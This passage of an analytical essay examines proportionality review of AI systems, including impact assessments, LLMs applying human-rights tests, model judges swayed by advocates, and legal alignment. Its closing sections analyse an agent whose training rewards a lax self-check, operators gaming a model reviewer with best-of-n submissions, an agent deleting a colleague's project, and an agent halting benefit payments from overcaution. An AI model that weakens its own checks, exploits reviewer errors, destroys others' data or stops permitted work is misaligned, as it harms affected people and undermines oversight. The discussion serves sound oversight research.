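Averages are best avoided because they can hide a serious risk to one right. If an assessor did use numbers from 1 for low to 4 for very high, a credit model that posed a very high risk to equal treatment and a low risk to three other rights would average 1.75, which is below medium. Adding 31 rights that the model hardly affects, each scored 1, would lower the average to about 1.09. An operator could therefore make its system look safer by listing more rights. Long lists are possible because the method's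 annex gives examples from 35 articles of the EU Charter. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights in the AI Act and argue that AI can affect others too.

Without an average, the assessor can't always rank two designs. One may be high-risk for privacy and low-risk for equal treatment, and the other the reverse. The assessor then has to say which right matters more in this case, and why. That is harder than comparing two totals, but it shows the affected people what they would need to dispute.

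The ratings cover only harm. To weigh harm against gain, a reviewer would need an equally careful account of the gain, with evidence that the system will produce it. The method also addresses a weakness of data protection assessments. Mantelero argues that assessors who look at every right through data protection categories obscure their reasons and, in practice, pay little attention to other rights.

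### The British aid for assessing models

Britain's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a set of questions from the Technology Advisory Panel (TAP), comes closer to the necessity stage. TAP advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees state surveillance. The aid is meant to help people inside or outside government decide whether an AI model is the right tool for a task. It states that it is not the legal test of proportionality under Britain's surveillance law. Its questions cover a model's concept, development and operation, and the use of its results.

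| Stage of the court's test | Article 27 of the AI Act | The British aid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Takes the intended purpose as given | Takes the purpose as given |
| Suitability | No question | Why is the past a good predictor of future behaviour? Is the testing adequate? |
| Necessity | No question | Why would fixed rules not do? Could the model use less data? |
| Balancing | Asks about risks of harm, not about the gain | What do false positives and false negatives cost, and how urgent is the task? |

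Several of the aid's questions bear directly on optimisation pressure. One is whether the operator can produce results in stages and stop partway, to avoid producing results it doesn't need. A benefits agency, for example, could work through its risk scores in batches and stop once further investigations did more harm than good. Another is whether more intrusion during training could reduce intrusion in use. An agency might read 5,000 people's bank statements once to build a model that needs only the claim forms of everyone else. A third is whether one model's results feed directly into another, which matters when an operator limits one system but not the others it relies on.

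But the aid is voluntary and sets no pass mark. IPCO's TAP says that its questions have "no correct or incorrect answers", so an operator could answer them all thoughtfully and still deploy a disproportionate system. The aid is useful preparation for review, but it is a poor substitute for a reviewer who can refuse approval.

### Language models on human rights cases

An operator or regulator could ask a language model to apply the test instead of relying on people alone. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 30 recent free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court follows four steps in these cases. It asks whether there was an interference with free expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary, which includes whether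 it was proportionate.

The model received the facts as the court had stated them, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the court had cited. It had to write an assessment and predict whether the court would find a violation. The researchers used three sets of instructions. One did not explain how to reason about free-speech cases, one set out the steps as a legal expert would, and one had the model work out the steps from the court's guide. Three senior law students and three other language models then compared the assessments in 22 of the cases with the court's reasoning and rated how thorough each step was from 1 to 5.

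| Instructions | Steps present (students) | Thoroughness (students) | Thoroughness (models) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method given | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps drawn from the court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

GPT-5.4 usually included each step of the test even when its instructions gave no method. It most often left out lawfulness, which the students found in about 90% of these assessments. They found the necessity step in about 95%, but when it was present, it was also where they saw the most serious differences from the court's reasoning, whatever the instructions.

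One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The court accepted that these were riskier than published books, because outsiders could hide messages in a large stack of paper and staff could not reasonably check it all. Both assessments that the students compared in this case missed this practical point, and both scored only 2 for proportionality. A reviewer of an optimising system needs the same kind of practical knowledge. Whether a milder search would work as well may depend on how many files a caseworker can read in a day.

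The predictions are less impressive than they look, because the court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases and a program that always predicted "violation" would have been right 77% of the time. The expert's steps made the reasoning more thorough but did not improve the predictions, and across all the assessments, thoroughness was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct. A regulator therefore could not establish that a model reasons well by counting how often its predictions match a court's rulings.

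Raina and colleagues call the reasoning shallow, although its average ratings were around 4 out of 5. They base this criticism more on close reading of the assessments, and on the weakness at the last step, than on the averages. The study is small and covers one right and one model, and newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 also lacked some information the court had, such as the parties' agreement in the prison case that the interference was lawful.

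The three models that rated the assessments agreed with one another more than the students did, after correcting for chance, but each matched the students' average ratings only weakly. They also overrated the proportionality step. If a regulator used one model to apply the test and three more to check it, all four could make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like evidence that the assessment was correct.

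The written assessment also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. GPT-5.4 averaged between about 1,700 and 3,600 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per case, and OpenAI does not release that reasoning. A judge's private thoughts are hidden too, but a judge signs the written reasons and has to defend them to colleagues and the public.

### How easily a model judge changes its mind

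Suttle and Lillis studied what happens when two sides argue before a language model. They took 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was plainly wrong. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty others, or the same models with different settings, then acted as judges and chose a winner.

The quality of the arguments affected all 20 judges. Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side of each case, so every advocate should have won about half the time if quality made no difference. Instead, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were fairly steady judges, with the stronger side winning about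 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 66% to 70% for DeepSeek's models.

A judge should be open to persuasion, so these figures don't prove that the models judged badly. They also don't show whether human judges would be steadier, and in the Israeli experiment lawyers' politics strongly affected their answers about proportionality. A low figure isn't always a good sign. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models resist persuasion because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. A small model on its minimal reasoning setting was the judge least affected when the strongest advocate faced the weakest.

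In a proportionality review, the operator will usually have the better advocate. A bank can pay for lawyers and the best available models, while a customer may write her complaint on her phone. The test gives a skilled advocate many chances to influence the result, because small changes in how the reviewer rates the harm or the evidence can reverse it.

An operator could also optimise against the reviewer. Suppose a regulator reviews submissions with a model that anyone can buy. A bank could generate 1,000 versions of its submission, run each through its own copy of the model, and send in the one that scores best. This is best-of-n selection with the reviewer as the proxy, and as with other proxies, the winning version may score best partly because of the reviewer's errors. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping its model private and having people decide close cases, but operators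 would still learn something about what the model accepts from every published decision.

### Legal reasoning inside AI systems

Some researchers want AI systems to use legal reasoning in their own decisions, as part of a programme called legal alignment. Kolt and colleagues describe three ways law could guide AI. Developers could make systems follow the content of the law, so that a system writing an advertisement would not commit fraud. They could borrow methods of legal reasoning for situations that no rule covers. Or they could borrow legal structures, such as the rules on when an employee must ask for instructions and what an employee may delegate.

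A proportionality test applied by an AI system would fit best under legal reasoning. Kolt and colleagues say that current approaches to alignment mostly lack the law's methods for handling conflicts between values, including balancing tests and proportionality analysis. They give this as a reason to draw on law, but do not explain how a system would apply the test's four stages.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares AI models to judges. A judge starts from rules and past cases, and has to choose between interests when these do not settle the matter. A model similarly draws on patterns in its training data, and developers try to steer it towards certain values when several answers are possible. The comparison suggests that precedents could make balancing more predictable. If a benefits agency kept a public record of the searches that reviewers had approved and rejected, its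 system could compare a new search with the closest examples instead of weighing privacy against money from scratch each time.

But a judge settles a dispute between two other parties, whereas an AI agent usually works for one of the parties. The agent is more like the police officer who has to apply a proportionality test before each deployment of facial recognition in London. Under the law, the officer is expected to consider people's rights, but the officer's judgment isn't final.

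Developers already write rules for conflicts between values. According to Kolt and colleagues, the original version of Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models contained conflicting values and offered little help in resolving the conflicts. They describe the revised version as an attempt to address this. OpenAI's Model Spec arranges its rules in a "chain of command", in which some take priority over others. Kolt and colleagues think it still leaves hard questions about which rules or values should come first.

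A ranking of rules doesn't replace balancing. It can settle what happens when a user's request breaks a higher rule, but not how much privacy to give up for how much safety when rules of the same rank protect both, or how far a system should pursue a permitted goal.

The necessity stage would be easier to write down, as a rule that the system should prefer the less drastic of two equally effective actions. Suppose a coding agent needs 10 gigabytes of disk space and can get it by deleting either temporary files or a colleague's old project. Under the rule, it should delete the temporary files. But if the agent is told to free as much space as possible, deleting both is more effective than deleting one, and the rule no longer protects the project. For the rule to protect it, the person giving the instruction has to say how much space is enough.

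Kolt and colleagues also point out that the law gets much of its authority from public institutions, while companies write their models' rules with little public input. A company could teach its model to reason like a constitutional court, but the model would still lack the court's authority. That lack matters most when the model has to choose a limit itself, and least when it applies one that a legislature has set.

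### A judge in its own cause

The usual objection to self-review is that nobody should judge their own case. This applies to an AI system even if it has no interests in the human sense, because training can produce the same bias.

Suppose an AI agent at a benefits agency earns 10 points for each action it carries out and nothing for an action that its own proportionality check blocks. Of 1,000 actions it proposes, 300 would do too much harm. With a strict check that blocks all 300, the agent earns 7,000 points, while with a lax check that blocks only 50 of them, it earns 9,500. Training that favours higher scores will therefore favour the lax check, even though nobody intended this.

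The agency could correct this with an outside audit. Suppose auditors examine a random share a of the agent's actions, recognise every harmful one they examine, and deduct D points for each. The lax version gains 2,500 points from the 250 harmful actions it lets through, and loses 250 × a × D on average. The strict version therefore comes out ahead only if

a × D > 10.

If the auditors examine 5% of the actions, each deduction has to exceed 200 points. Self-review can work under these conditions only because somebody else checks it. If the auditors miss some kinds of harm, the agent can learn to allow those harms.

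A separate model could apply the test. If its developers don't reward it for the agent's success, it is less likely to be lax. A third model could argue for the people affected, so that the reviewer gets arguments from both sides. This would be better than having the agent review itself, but the models might still make the same errors, and the side with the stronger advocate would have an advantage.

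The objection is too strong if it rules out self-review altogether. Officials judge the proportionality of their own actions every day, and a police force would be worse if nobody did this, however good the courts were. An AI agent that takes thousands of steps an hour can't wait for a person to approve each one. The objection also applies equally to an agency that fills in its own impact assessment, so it gives no reason to trust the agency's staff more than its software.

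A workable rule would let the system drop a search it considers disproportionate, or choose a milder one, without asking anyone. If the system concludes that a serious interference is justified, such as stopping someone's payments, an independent reviewer would decide whether to allow it. For light interferences, such as checking the sums on a form, the system could go ahead within published limits, and auditors could examine a sample afterwards.

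Refusing to act can also do harm. If an agent stops halfway through the monthly benefit payments because it doubts whether it should be reading the records, it leaves people without money for rent. The agency would have to decide in advance what the agent does when it has such doubts, and in this case the safest choice would be to keep paying.
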